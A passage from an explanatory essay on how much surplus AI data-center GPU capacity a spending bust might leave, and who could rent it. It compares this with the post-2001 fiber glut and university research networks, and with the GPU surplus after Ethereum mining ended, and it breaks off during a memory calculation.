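# Surplus AI data-center capacity after a spending bust, and who would get to use it

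## What a spending bust would leave behind

An AI data center houses specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), on which companies train and run AI models. The industry calls this computing capacity compute and rents it out by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali 2026) puts the 2026 capital expenditure (capex) of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at about $700 billion. Capex is spending on long-lived assets, here chiefly data centers, chips and power equipment. The paper calls the five companies hyperscalers, a term that usually means the largest cloud companies but here includes Meta. As a share of the US economy, their spending was on course to exceed peak spending on either the Apollo program or the interstate highways.

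Investors finance AI data centers because they expect adequate returns. If they stopped expecting them, there would be a spending bust. Capital spending would fall sharply, but the chips already installed would remain. Those chips might then provide more capacity than customers would buy at existing prices, and the price of a GPU-hour would drop.

Cheap compute might help safety research, meaning work on finding, understanding and reducing the harm AI systems may do, because academic and nonprofit groups could afford experiments beyond their current budgets. It might also spread capabilities to developers who take less care, or to people who mean harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological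 weapons. Someone who trains or modifies a model on rented chips can leave such safeguards out. Both effects could occur, since a lower price reaches every renter. Which is larger depends largely on who is short of compute today and who still has money after the bust.

No general bust had happened by 4 December 2026. GPU rents rose for most of the year, and some fell in November. Whether the boom is a bubble is in dispute. Ramzanali, a sceptic, cites J.P. Morgan's forecast of $5 trillion in AI infrastructure investment over five years. Justifying that investment would take $650 billion a year in revenue, or $2 trillion according to Bain, a consultancy. He compares this with 2025 revenues of $13 billion for OpenAI and $4 billion for Anthropic, though he notes in a footnote that both companies had reached an annual pace of about $19 billion by March 2026. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang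 and Chen (2026) point to the $81.6 billion that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, earned in a single quarter. They conclude that the technology is real and the bubble is local, and they list speculative data-center projects among the weak spots. If they are right, a bust could empty some data centers while Nvidia and Amazon went on making money.

### The parts of a data center

Electricity arrives through a grid connection, equipment on the site distributes it to racks of servers, and a cooling system removes the heat. A common server design holds eight GPUs. Short, very fast links join the GPUs inside a server, and a wider network joins the servers. The site's best use depends largely on the speed of that wider network. A fast one lets thousands of GPUs work together on a single training run, but GPUs on a slow one are better suited to many small jobs. At peak, the GPUs draw only about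 40 percent of the electricity at a leading AI site, according to an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI, reported by Singh (2026) in *Explained*.

Buildings and power equipment last much longer than chips, as Feeley (2026) notes in a discussion of Meta's accounts in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*. Since January 2025, Meta has spread the cost of most of its servers and network equipment over the same period in its accounts, 5.5 years.

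A long-lived building does not suit every generation of chip, though. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) describes racks at Brookhaven National Laboratory that supply 70 kilowatts to five servers of Nvidia H100 chips. A single rack of Nvidia's newer GB300 system can require liquid cooling and up to 142 kilowatts, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*. After a bust, the cheapest use for a hall built for H100s would probably be to keep running them.

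Utilities have also built power lines and plants for these sites. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, thinks that if many data centers closed, much of the local equipment would be unnecessary but long-distance transmission lines would still be useful.

### How fast a GPU loses value

GPUs are physically durable. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and Microsoft retired the V100 eight years after its launch. Zeoli (2026), an investor, writes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that the chips still worked in both cases. His best evidence on failure comes from Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois, where staff replaced four of 448 A100s over 895 days and two of 608 H100s over 146 days. Those are annual replacement rates of 0.36 percent for A100s and 0.82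 percent for H100s.

Delta's record may make the chips look more durable than they would be at a company training models, which works its chips harder. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analysed Delta's logs up to May 2024 and found its A100s about 51 percent utilized and its H100s, then new, only about 20 percent. Zeoli also cites Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where 27,756 V100s ran at over 80 percent utilization for five and a half years and only 0.4 percent ever showed a certain serious memory error. But Cui and colleagues found that memory on Delta was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU, so few memory errors are weak evidence about the other components. Even so, neither record resembles that of a fleet that fails within three years.

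The livelier argument concerns economic life, the period over which a chip earns enough to be worth owning. The estimates run from one year to more than eight:

- Jarc, a sceptic whom Fortune (2025) quoted, puts it at one or two years, because Nvidia now releases new chips annually.
- Michael Burry, the investor whom *The Big Short* made famous, believes in a replacement cycle of two to three years. On that basis, as the National Law Review recounts, the big cloud companies would overstate their earnings by more than $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.
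- Nvidia answered that its customers write chips off over four to six years. By October 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was claiming eight years or more, as the Russian news item *Nvidia* (2026) relates.

The buyers disagree among themselves. In 2025 Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers while Meta lengthened its own.

Current practice supports those who expect AI chips to have long useful lives. The head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, said it had never retired an A100 server, and a Google executive said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old chips were fully loaded. ServerNews' *AWS*, which reports both remarks, suggests that the two men may have been trying to reassure investors. Their remarks are also hard to use to predict what would happen after a bust, because both described a market in which customers wanted more compute than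 anyone could supply. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the same market when he said, in the interview Feeley discusses, that an H100 was worth more than a year earlier. Old chips keep their value in a shortage, which a bust would end. Rajgopal (2026) adds in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip can work for years and still have been a bad investment.

How long the chips physically last matters most for who gets them. By the time a researcher rents one, the owner has already taken the loss, and the researcher only needs the chip to run.

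### The lowest rent an owner would accept

An owner deciding whether to build a data center needs to expect rent that covers all its costs, including the price of the chips. Once the chips are installed, that money is spent whether or not anyone rents them, so the owner does better to accept any rent above the cost of running them than to leave them idle.

Zeoli's figures allow a rough calculation of both thresholds. He assumes that an H100 bought in late 2023 cost $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage, and that it is rented out for 6,132 hours a year and costs $0.40 an hour to run. Spread over six years, the purchase price comes to $1.09 an hour and the full cost to about $1.49, before interest. Over four years the full cost is $2.03, and over two years $3.66. The dispute over useful life therefore affects the full cost but not the $0.40 running cost.

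Surplus compute is installed, working capacity that no user will pay the full cost of. Users will still pay enough to cover the cost of running it, so the machines are worth switching on even though the investment has failed.

The lower threshold deserves a closer look, starting with electricity:

*electricity cost per GPU-hour = server power per GPU (kW) × site overhead factor × price per kWh*

The overhead factor is the site's total electricity use divided by what the servers use, so it accounts for cooling and losses. Latif and colleagues measured the power draw of an eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven. The server drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts, or 0.99 per GPU, while training a language model with 13 billion parameters. It peaked at 8.48 kilowatts under a stress test, below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025)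 found that estimates from rated power miss the real draw by 27 to 37 percent.

Overhead and electricity prices vary by site, so the table applies the measured 0.99 kilowatts to a range of assumed values and gives the cost in US cents per GPU-hour.

| Price of electricity | Overhead 1.1 | Overhead 1.3 | Overhead 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents per kWh | 5.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| 8 cents per kWh | 8.7 | 10.3 | 11.9 |
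| 12 cents per kWh | 13.1 | 15.4 | 17.8 |

A figure from the middle of the table is ten cents an hour for power. Zeoli puts colocation, the rent for room and cooling in someone else's building, at $0.36 an hour for an A100, and it may well cost more for an H100, which draws more power. Together, power and colocation come to $0.46. Cui and colleagues found Delta's GPU servers available 99.5 percent of the time, but they project that an operator running large jobs would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cover failures, which raises the total to between $0.48 and $0.55. With a few cents for staff, the floor is around 50 to 60 cents an hour.

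On 14 September 2026 an H100 rented for $2.75 an hour on the spot market. That price could fall by nearly 80% before owners had reason to switch the machines off.

The floor would differ between owners. An owner whose building has no other possible tenant has already sunk the cost of the space too, and might charge much less. A server that is idle but switched on still draws 1.86 kilowatts, so taking on a customer adds only about 0.76 kilowatts per GPU, or eight cents an hour on the middle assumptions. The floor would be higher if someone offered a good price for the chip itself, because the owner would sell it rather than rent it out cheaply. It would also be higher where electricity is scarce, because an old GPU takes up power that a newer one could use to earn more.

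Debt affects who owns the chips but not the floor on rents. A neocloud, a company that mainly rents out GPUs, often bought with borrowed money, may go bankrupt at a rent of $1.20 an hour. Whoever buys its machines from the creditors can make a profit at that same rent.

### Idle chips that are not surplus

Plenty of GPUs already stand idle, in the middle of a shortage, and it would be easy to mistake them for an early surplus.

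Some AI chips sit unused for lack of electricity, and the press calls them dark GPUs. In October 2026 Business Insider reported, from internal emails, that AWS expected to receive $5 billion worth of Nvidia racks in August and about $3 billion a month after that, and was keeping some of them in warehouses because certain sites lacked the power to run them. Amazon replied that storing finished hardware near its destination is good practice, and IBTimes UK cautions that the emails do not show that all the incoming racks are idle. The critic Ed Zitron has estimated that $200 billion to $300 billion worth of chips across the industry lack power or sit in storage. Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) repeats his figure without explaining how he calculated it. The same article reports that AWS revenue grew 37 percent in the second quarter and that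 customers had signed contracts for another $496 billion, so these chips are not surplus, because customers are waiting for them. A bust might turn them into surplus if customers withdrew and power became available from other chips.

Other GPUs are rented but barely used. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81 percent of enterprises running AI in production said the GPUs they use sit idle at least half the time. Cast AI, which sells software to fix this problem, measured average GPU use of 5 percent across tens of thousands of cloud clusters, as TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* reports. Stevens (2026), in *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages*, relays a similar complaint from another vendor, ScaleOps. Both vendors have a commercial interest in reporting low use, but the survey found it too. The idle GPUs don't lower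 rental prices because customers are still paying for them. Companies over-reserve partly because they fear being unable to get capacity when they need it. In a bust that fear would fade and they would let reservations lapse, so the supply for rent could grow even if nobody installed another chip.

Chips are obsolete once their rent no longer covers their running cost. A low purchase price does not help, because the owner loses money on every hour of use. The A100 had not reached this point by September 2026. Six years after its launch, it rented for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour against running costs of about $0.40. In a deep enough bust, the oldest chips would reach it first and be scrapped instead of going to researchers.

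### A bust in one industry, or a general crash

Ramzanali distinguishes a sectoral bust, which he likens to the dot-com bust of 2000, from an economy-wide crash, which he likens to 2008. In a sectoral bust, the AI industry suffers most of the harm. Hyperscalers find it harder to borrow, halt construction and cut research, and some neoclouds go out of business. In an economy-wide crash, losses spread through lenders, insurers and pension funds until firms with no connection to AI cannot get credit.

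He fears the second outcome because so much of the money is borrowed and hard to trace. CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, had $14 billion of debt against $5 billion of revenue in 2025. Loans secured by GPUs exceed $20 billion, and tech companies have moved at least $120 billion of data-center debt off their balance sheets into separate legal entities.

Only a sectoral burst would leave both usable machines and people able to pay for them. Universities, foundations and governments would keep most of their budgets, and a failed neocloud's creditors would have good reason to keep its servers running at prices of 60 cents an hour or more. Newcomers bought fiber-optic cable cheaply in much this way after 2001. But the hyperscalers would also be solvent. Ramzanali counts over $350 billion in cash and liquid assets among them, and if their own customers still wanted compute, they could outbid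 any university for the better clusters. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubts that newcomers could challenge them by buying three-year-old chips at fire-sale prices.

A general crash would strand more chips and push rents lower, but it would also hurt the buyers. Endowments and donors would lose money on their shares, and tax revenue would fall in the recession. An operator that cannot borrow may be unable to pay its electricity bill during the months it takes to find new tenants, and working machines would then be shut off and unavailable at any price. In 2008 the federal government supplied trillions of dollars in loans, guarantees and purchases when private lenders would not. After a crash on that scale, public money might be the only source large enough to keep whole clusters running for research.

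## The fiber-optic glut after 2001

The telecom industry went through a bust at the start of the century. Companies that had laid optical cable across the United States went bankrupt, while homes and businesses kept paying for telephone and Internet service. The cable stayed in the ground, and universities ended up with a little of it.

Optical fiber is glass that carries data as pulses of light. Before it can be used, someone has to install lasers and receivers at the ends and amplifiers along the way, which the industry calls lighting the fiber. Fiber that carries no signal is called dark fiber.

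### The traffic forecast

From about 1997, the telecom industry planned around a claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim came from UUNet, a subsidiary of the telecom company WorldCom, and the US Commerce Department repeated it in 1998. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a September 2002 Wall Street Journal article by Yochi Dreazen, cited people familiar with the matter who said UUNet routinely counted its network's capacity as traffic. By then WorldCom admitted that traffic had rarely, if ever, grown that fast, but it denied meaning to mislead anyone.

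Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who worked at AT&T and later at the University of Minnesota, was among the first to question the claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In *Traffic Growth and Network Spending* (2002), he estimates that US Internet backbones, the main long-distance links, carried 16 terabytes in December 1994 and 1,500 in December 1996. The claimed rate was therefore roughly right for those two years, as the Web spread. After that, traffic about doubled each year, from 2,500–4,000 terabytes in December 1997 to 40,000–70,000 in December 2001. Over those four years, annual doubling multiplies traffic by 16, whereas doubling every 100 days would have multiplied it by about 25,000.

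Planners also applied the Internet's growth rate to the whole network, a second mistake that Odlyzko describes in *What caused the telecom crash*. At the end of 1997 the Internet took up only 10 percent of the bandwidth on US long-distance networks. Telephone calls took up 45 percent and were growing by 10 percent a year. Private data lines took up the other 45 percent and were growing by 40 percent. If those rates held for four years, total demand would grow by a factor of

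*0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4*

which matches Odlyzko's estimate of actual growth. Over the same four years, companies increased the miles of long-distance fiber fivefold. Better equipment, which sends many colors of light down one strand, raised the capacity of each strand about a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold while demand grew fourfold. Even if nobody had laid a mile of new cable, the new equipment could have met the growth in demand 25 times over.

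### Builders and bankruptcies

More than a dozen companies built networks, many between the same large cities. Kevin O'Hara, co-founder of the newcomer Level 3, recalls in IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) that the company was spending about $110 million a week. He says banks and stock investors were throwing money at it. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel also lent customers money to buy their products.

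A builder could fail even with a sound traffic forecast. Global Crossing, which laid a transatlantic cable to compete with the established telephone companies, correctly expected traffic to double each year. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a mailing-list discussion among network operators, Odlyzko explains that the company expected rivals to have trouble getting undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits. The rivals got all three, and many of them expected traffic to grow far faster. Global Crossing's expansion into land networks added to its losses.

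Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 and WorldCom in July. More than 60 companies in the sector failed during the period, according to Communications of the ACM. Corning, the largest maker of fiber, also idled plants and laid off 12,000 workers, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002). But Odlyzko's figures show that total revenue from telecom services was still rising, so plenty of solvent customers remained to use what the failed builders had left.

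### What the 2.7 percent figure measures

Accounts of the glut often say that only 2.7 percent of the fiber was in use. The number comes from Dreazen's article, which attributes it to the research firm TeleGeography and applies it to all "installed fiber" in the country. Later writers have changed its meaning. Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech 'glut'?* applies it only to fiber laid "in the preceding few years".

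Other estimates from the time differ widely because they measure different things. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) gives TeleGeography's figures for potential capacity, meaning what the cables could carry with every strand and every color of light in use. Lightwave's *TIA calls for more U.S. optical capacity* (2002) summarizes a white paper in which the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) counted strands that carried any light. Hardy's *Is too much fiber not enough?* (2002) explains that the investment bank Merrill Lynch compared average traffic with the capacity of working equipment.

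| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "Installed fiber" in use, United States, 2002 | 2.7% | Dreazen |
| Lit share of potential capacity into Chicago, early 2003 | 1.3% | Laser Focus World |
| Lit share of potential capacity in Europe, early 2003 | 1.8% | Laser Focus World |
| Lit share of strands in US long-distance networks, 2002 | 25% | Lightwave |
| Lit share of strands in US city networks, end of 2001 | 45–75% | Lightwave |
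| Average traffic as a share of working US capacity, 2002 | 10.7% | Hardy |

The 2.7 percent probably measures potential capacity. It is close to TeleGeography's other figures of that type, and too low to be a count of strands, since TeleGeography thought that about 10 percent of fibers carried traffic. If so, most of the unused 97 percent was capacity that, unlike idle GPUs in a data center, nobody could have used without buying more equipment.

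Laying some spare fiber was also sensible planning. Digging the trench cost far more than the fiber, so carriers laid cables with up to 432 strands to avoid digging again. Merrill Lynch estimated that networks normally use an average of 15 percent of their working capacity, because they need room for peaks. By that measure, 10.7 percent was low but not catastrophic.

Companies with fiber to sell used such arguments to deny that there was a glut. OFS Fitel, a fiber maker, estimated that peak traffic was ten times the average, multiplied Merrill Lynch's 10.7 percent by ten, and forecast a shortage by the following winter. With Merrill Lynch's own ratio of five or six, peak traffic would have filled only 54 to 64 percent of capacity. In *Is Fiber Glut Real?*, the consultancy TeleChoice and its client Williams Communications, a carrier, insisted that only three US routes had a glut. Odlyzko had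 concluded in *Internet growth myths*, while still at AT&T, that the glut was real and would take a long time to absorb, and prices supported his conclusion.

### The fall in bandwidth prices

In 2000, a circuit carrying 155 megabits a second between New York and Los Angeles cost $1.8 million a year. By the first quarter of 2002, a buyer could lease one for less than $150,000. *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002) takes both prices from TeleGeography, which found that prices between major US and European cities had fallen by about 70 percent a year for three years. Some were already at or below cost. TeleGeography analyst Stephan Beckert said that short-term costs and "the fear of bankruptcy court" now set prices.

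Prices then stopped falling on many of the busiest routes. In the third quarter of 2002 the New York–Los Angeles circuit averaged $17,720 a month, up 27 percent since June, according to Lightwave's *Long-haul bandwidth prices stabilising on key routes* (2002). That is about $213,000 a year, though it is not strictly comparable with the earlier $150,000 because sellers' prices for the same circuit could differ fourfold. Prices rose as some of the most aggressive sellers left routes while they restructured, and customers who had watched carriers collapse were willing to pay more for a stable one. Prices kept falling across the Pacific and within Asia, where new cables were still arriving.

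Bankruptcy removed some sellers, but the survivors came out of court without their old debts and could afford to charge less. Dreazen expected these carriers to undercut their rivals and cause more failures. A buyer could not count on the lowest price lasting, so it had reason to sign a long contract while sellers were desperate.

### Who got the surplus

Stronger carriers bought some of the networks. Level 3's shares had lost more than 95 percent of their value, but a group led by Warren Buffett invested $500 million in the company, which then began buying weaker rivals. Internet companies came later. In 2005 Google advertised for someone to negotiate contracts for dark (unused) fiber.

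Ordinary users gained from cheaper long-distance capacity, though less than the fall in prices suggests. Odlyzko estimated in October 2002 that carrying all US backbone traffic would cost about $2 billion a year at market prices. US businesses were spending about $15 billion a year on Internet connections, most of it on links and equipment at the edges of the network. Free backbone capacity would therefore have cut their spending by only about an eighth.

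Odlyzko's impression is that carriers left much of the fiber they laid around 2000 unused because better fiber came on the market, though he asked other engineers for firmer data. Carriers often buried four conduits and pulled cable through only one. He understands that some later pushed new fiber through the empty conduits, so the trench stayed useful longer than the original cable.

Demand eventually caught up. Cablefax's *TeleGeography Long Haul Bandwidth Demand Grows* reports that capacity needs in Europe and the United States grew by more than 50 percent a year after 2002, and that carriers met them by adding wavelengths (separate colors of light) to their existing networks. IEEE ComSoc says video streaming helped absorb much of the surplus in the early 2010s. Yet according to Communications of the ACM, companies installed 19 million miles of new fiber in the United States in 2011, the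 most since 2000, while much of the old capacity was still unused, though nobody knew how much.

### What the universities bought

Universities had long rented ready-to-use connections from carriers. The glut let them control the fiber itself, usually through an indefeasible right of use, a long lease that makes the holder responsible for the strand. These leases usually ran for 20 years, though some were as short as five, according to Campus Technology's *Lighting Up the Network* (2003). The university also had to buy the equipment to send data over the fiber.

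Internet2, a networking organization of American research universities, set up a company called FiberCo to buy fiber for them. In May 2003 Level 3 (2003) announced a multi-million-dollar agreement to supply FiberCo with dark fiber between cities. FiberCo passed the fiber on to regional groups of universities and did not run a network itself. By early 2005 it had supplied six of these groups, along with Internet2 and a new national network. Corbato and Cotter (2005) put the total at more than 5,600 route-miles, counting each stretch of cable once however many strands it holds.

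The national network was National LambdaRail, named after the Greek letter that stands for wavelength. Old Dominion University (2003), which belonged to a regional consortium that joined it, gave the terms:

- The network would cost an estimated $80 million over its first five years.
- Each regional node had to pay $5 million.
- The fiber lease ran for 20 years.
- Members of Old Dominion's consortium each paid about $100,000 a year for five years.

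The first link ran 674 miles from Pittsburgh to Chicago over fiber that National LambdaRail had bought from Level 3. Cisco began work in early September 2003, installed equipment every 100 kilometers, and handed over seven wavelengths of 10 gigabits a second each on 14 November. Together they could carry 70 gigabits a second, compared with average traffic of about 300 gigabits a second on all US Internet backbones a year earlier. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center told Internet2 (2003) that it had chosen this option over leased fiber because it was flexible and available quickly.

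A later 766-mile link from Washington to Atlanta used one pair of fiber strands. It began with eight wavelengths and had room for 40, according to Converge Digest's *National LambdaRail Lights its Network*. The universities could therefore add capacity later by buying equipment for each end of the link, without leasing more fiber. That equipment was expensive, but Cisco sold it to them at a steep discount, and telecom companies donated some of the fiber.

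By mid-2004 the planned network was more than 10,000 miles long, and its five-year budget had grown to between $80 million and $100 million. That comes to $1,600 to $2,000 per mile per year. At the average price of late 2002, a university buying 10 gigabits a second from New York to Los Angeles in 155-megabit circuits would have paid about $13.7 million a year. A sensible buyer would have insisted on a bulk discount, but the undiscounted price for that one route was not far below the $16 million to $20 million a year that the universities budgeted for the entire national network.

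States built their own versions. Three public universities got fiber in the Chicago and Detroit areas under a contract worth more than $1 million (Converge Digest, *Level 3 Provides Dark Fiber to Michigan*, 2004). Their equipment could send up to 200 wavelengths over each pair of strands. In Florida, ten universities became part-owners of a similar network (Conrad and Sarjeant, 2005).

All this took up very little of the surplus. At the end of 2001 the United States had 170 million kilometers of fiber, counting each strand separately, and 23 percent of it was in long-distance systems, according to the market researcher KMI in Laser Focus World. A pair of strands running 10,000 miles comes to about 32,000 kilometers, less than a tenth of one percent of the long-distance total. Research networks needed only a small share of the fiber, but it had to follow suitable routes, and they also needed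 money for equipment and an organization able to sign a lease.

National LambdaRail closed years before its 20-year lease ended. In 2011 an institute led by Patrick Soon-Shiong, a billionaire physician who wanted to use the network for health data, took it over. Flinn Foundation's *With $100 million for high-speed data network, Phoenix-based Institute for Advanced Health* (2011) reports that the institute took financial responsibility for the network, by then 12,000 miles long, with a $100 million commitment. The next year National LambdaRail transferred its operations center to CENIC, California's research network (Converge Digest, 2012). Wikipedia's *National LambdaRail* reports that a promised upgrade never happened and that the network closed in March 2014, little more than ten years after its first link opened.

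### Fiber and GPUs compared

In October 2026 Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund Citadel, used the fiber glut to warn about AI. "We built more fibre than we had demand for," he said on Bloomberg Talks, and prices "just went straight down". If GPU supply came to exceed demand, he said, "marginal pricing will actually go into freefall". IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry* contrasts his warning with a reply from the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whose firm found that H100 rents had risen 45 percent since the previous December. Palihapitiya attributed the rise to the shortage of electricity.

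The rise in rents is good evidence that there was no glut at the time. Bandwidth prices, by contrast, were already falling by about 70 percent annually before most of the big bankruptcies. But Griffin was describing what would happen if supply overtook demand, which could still happen despite today's shortage.

Martin Alderson, a software developer, makes a stronger reply in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, arguing that growing demand would absorb a surplus of GPUs within two or three years. The energy efficiency of AI chips improves by about 40 percent a year, or a little under fourfold in four years, whereas better optical equipment increased the capacity of each fiber strand a hundredfold in the same time. Meanwhile, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use many times more computing than a chat does. His point about supply is persuasive,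 because better equipment contributed more to the fiber glut than new cable did, but his point about demand is weaker. Internet traffic kept doubling every year through the telecom bust, and builders failed because they had planned for even faster growth. Even a two-year surplus would be long enough to bankrupt an indebted neocloud and put its GPUs on the market.

If that happened, the new users would have less time than the universities had in 2003. Fiber makers design for 25 or 30 years of service, so a strand could sit unused for a decade and still be useful when video streaming arrived. GPUs have much shorter useful lives. National LambdaRail's first link opened 22 months after Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy. If a research consortium took that long to acquire a GPU cluster, the cluster could lose much of its remaining value, so the consortium would need its money and legal structure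 in place before a bust.

GPUs also cost more to run than dark fiber, which uses no power. A university could leave spare strands alone until it needed them. At the floor of 50 to 60 cents per GPU-hour worked out earlier, running 1,000 H100s for a year would cost $4.4 million to $5.3 million, about what a regional member paid for five years of National LambdaRail. A university that received the GPUs as a gift would still have to pay that every year.

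New equipment usually made good fiber more valuable, because the owner could replace the equipment at the ends and keep the glass. But Hardy describes older fiber that was poorly suited to faster equipment, and operators switched off TAT-8, the first transatlantic fiber cable, because a single wavelength on a newer cable carried about 18 times as much as all of TAT-8. A GPU is more like TAT-8 than unused fiber on land, because its owner cannot fit it with a newer processor and each new generation makes it less attractive. More efficient software can get more work out of it, but usually helps newer chips too.

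Universities had few competitors for fiber between Pittsburgh and Chicago, because it was useful only to someone who wanted to send data along that route, and several carriers already had plenty there. But GPUs can serve customers anywhere over a network, and their owner can ship them to any building with enough power and cooling. A research group would therefore have to compete for them with companies around the world, subject to export rules.

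Small buyers would find GPUs far easier to use than fiber. To get fiber, universities had to form consortia, sign leases of up to 20 years and buy equipment. Internet2 only later offered its members single wavelengths beyond its own network. By contrast, a researcher can already rent one GPU for an hour and stop when the experiment ends. Large training runs are an exception because they need a cluster whose servers share a fast network. If such a cluster is sold a few servers at a time, the buyers lose that shared network, so a group that needs an intact cluster may again need partners.

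Carriers also could do little with spare fiber except sell it or leave it dark, because they could not create enough traffic to fill it themselves. An AI developer, by contrast, can use spare GPUs for a larger training run or more experiments. If Google or Meta had more chips than their customers needed, much of the surplus might never reach the rental market. Outsiders would be more likely to get capacity from a bankrupt neocloud, because its creditors would have no models of their own to train.

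## GPU surpluses after Ethereum mining ended and in China's new data centers

GPUs have been in surplus twice since 2022. On 15 September 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped paying people to run them, and the owners of millions of cards lost their main source of income from them. In China, local governments and private investors opened hundreds of AI data centers from 2023 onward and could not find enough customers. These surpluses are closer precedents for an AI spending bust than the fiber glut is, because they consisted largely of working processors.

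### The end of Ethereum mining

A cryptocurrency needs a way to decide who may add the next batch of transactions to its shared record. Until September 2022, Ethereum used mining, in which computers raced to solve a puzzle by trying huge numbers of possible answers, and the winner received new coins. Most Ethereum miners used GPUs, usually the graphics cards that Nvidia and AMD sell for video games. A rule change called the Merge then replaced the race with a random choice among people who have put up coins as a deposit, so miners could no longer earn coins by guessing quickly.

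Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022), a personal blog post, estimates that the end of mining released roughly 20 million GPUs, but gives no source. Better-documented figures support this estimate. McDonald's *Ethereum Emissions* (2021) found that a typical card drew 109 watts, and its efficiency estimates imply 37 to 52 million guesses a second per card. De Vries's *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability* (2022) reports that the whole network made 871 trillion guesses a second on the day before the Merge, which would have required 17 to 24 million typical cards. The true number was somewhat lower because some miners used machines built only for mining, which had almost no other use afterward.

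The GPUs used to mine Ethereum were cheap. Harper, in *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*, values them at $7.19 billion in total, or about $360 each if there were 20 million. That is less than a hundredth of the $40,000 that Zeoli allows for an H100 and its share of a server.

Three popular Nvidia cards, the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090, lost 60 or 61 percent of their price between August 2021 and August 2022, according to Harper. This was before the Merge, but miners knew it was coming, so they stopped buying and many sold early. Prices also fell because a worldwide chip shortage had inflated them in 2021, mining had become less profitable, and Nvidia was about to release its next generation of cards. Harper expected a further drop of about 25 percent by the end of 2022. An AI spending bust would probably come with less notice, so more of the price drop would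 come afterward.

### Where the cards went

The easiest option for Ethereum miners was to mine another coin. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much computing power moved to other coins that GPUs can mine, using the speeds of 12 common cards to convert it to an Ethereum equivalent. At the peak, at least 41 percent of Ethereum's former computing power had moved to other coins. Five months later, at least 12 percent was still mining them.

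That was close to what the industry had expected. Before the Merge, Ethan Vera of Luxor, which ran a mining pool, estimated that other coins could support only about 100 trillion guesses a second. The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after the Merge* reports that this would leave up to 90 percent of the network with no use for its GPUs in mining.

Few miners stayed because most could no longer cover their electricity. By De Vries's figures, miners earned about $22.1 million a day in the week before the Merge, or $1.10 per card if there were 20 million cards. A typical card used about 3.3 kilowatt-hours a day, including McDonald's allowances for the power supply, the rest of the computer and cooling. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that cost 33 cents. Five months later, the same amount of guessing earned about an eighth as much, or 14 cents a day, according to Kiffer and colleagues.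 Only owners who paid less than about four cents per kilowatt-hour could still cover the electricity. Some miners who carried on anyway wrote on discussion forums that they were betting on a coin's price, heating their homes with the cards or acting on conviction.

An equal fall in rent, to an eighth of September's $2.75 an hour, would leave an H100 earning 34 cents an hour, which is also below its running cost. But Ethereum ended its payments to miners overnight by changing a rule, while demand from AI customers would have to disappear almost completely for rent to fall that far.

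Nobody knows where most of the other cards went. The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* (2022) gives an estimate that as many as 20 to 30 percent of miners shut down altogether. Many sold their cards second-hand, and some rented them through online marketplaces. De Vries notes that GPUs could go into cloud computing, AI or gaming, but that former mining devices cannot be tracked to their new uses.

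The electricity and the buildings were easier to reuse. De Vries cites reports that Bitcoin miners, who use specialised machines, moved into the space that Ethereum miners had left. Before that, between 250,000 and 500,000 new Bitcoin machines had reportedly sat unused, partly for lack of rack space. *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (DSHR's Blog, 2022) argues that most of the freed power went to Bitcoin. An AI data center could likewise get a new tenant even if its old chips were scrapped.

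### Why mining cards made poor training clusters

Twenty million mining GPUs are less useful for AI research than they might seem, because mining needs much less memory than training a large model and almost no communication between cards.

McDonald cites figures from mining software in November 2021, when the RTX 3070 made up 17 percent of the Nvidia cards it monitored and the RX 580 33 percent of the AMD cards. Each has 8 gigabytes of memory, against 80 on a standard H100. A common way of training a language model needs about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Two bytes hold the parameter, two hold the correction that training computes for it, and 12 hold a more precise copy and running averages of past corrections. For a model with 7 billion parameters:

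*7 billion × 16 bytes = 112 gigabytes*

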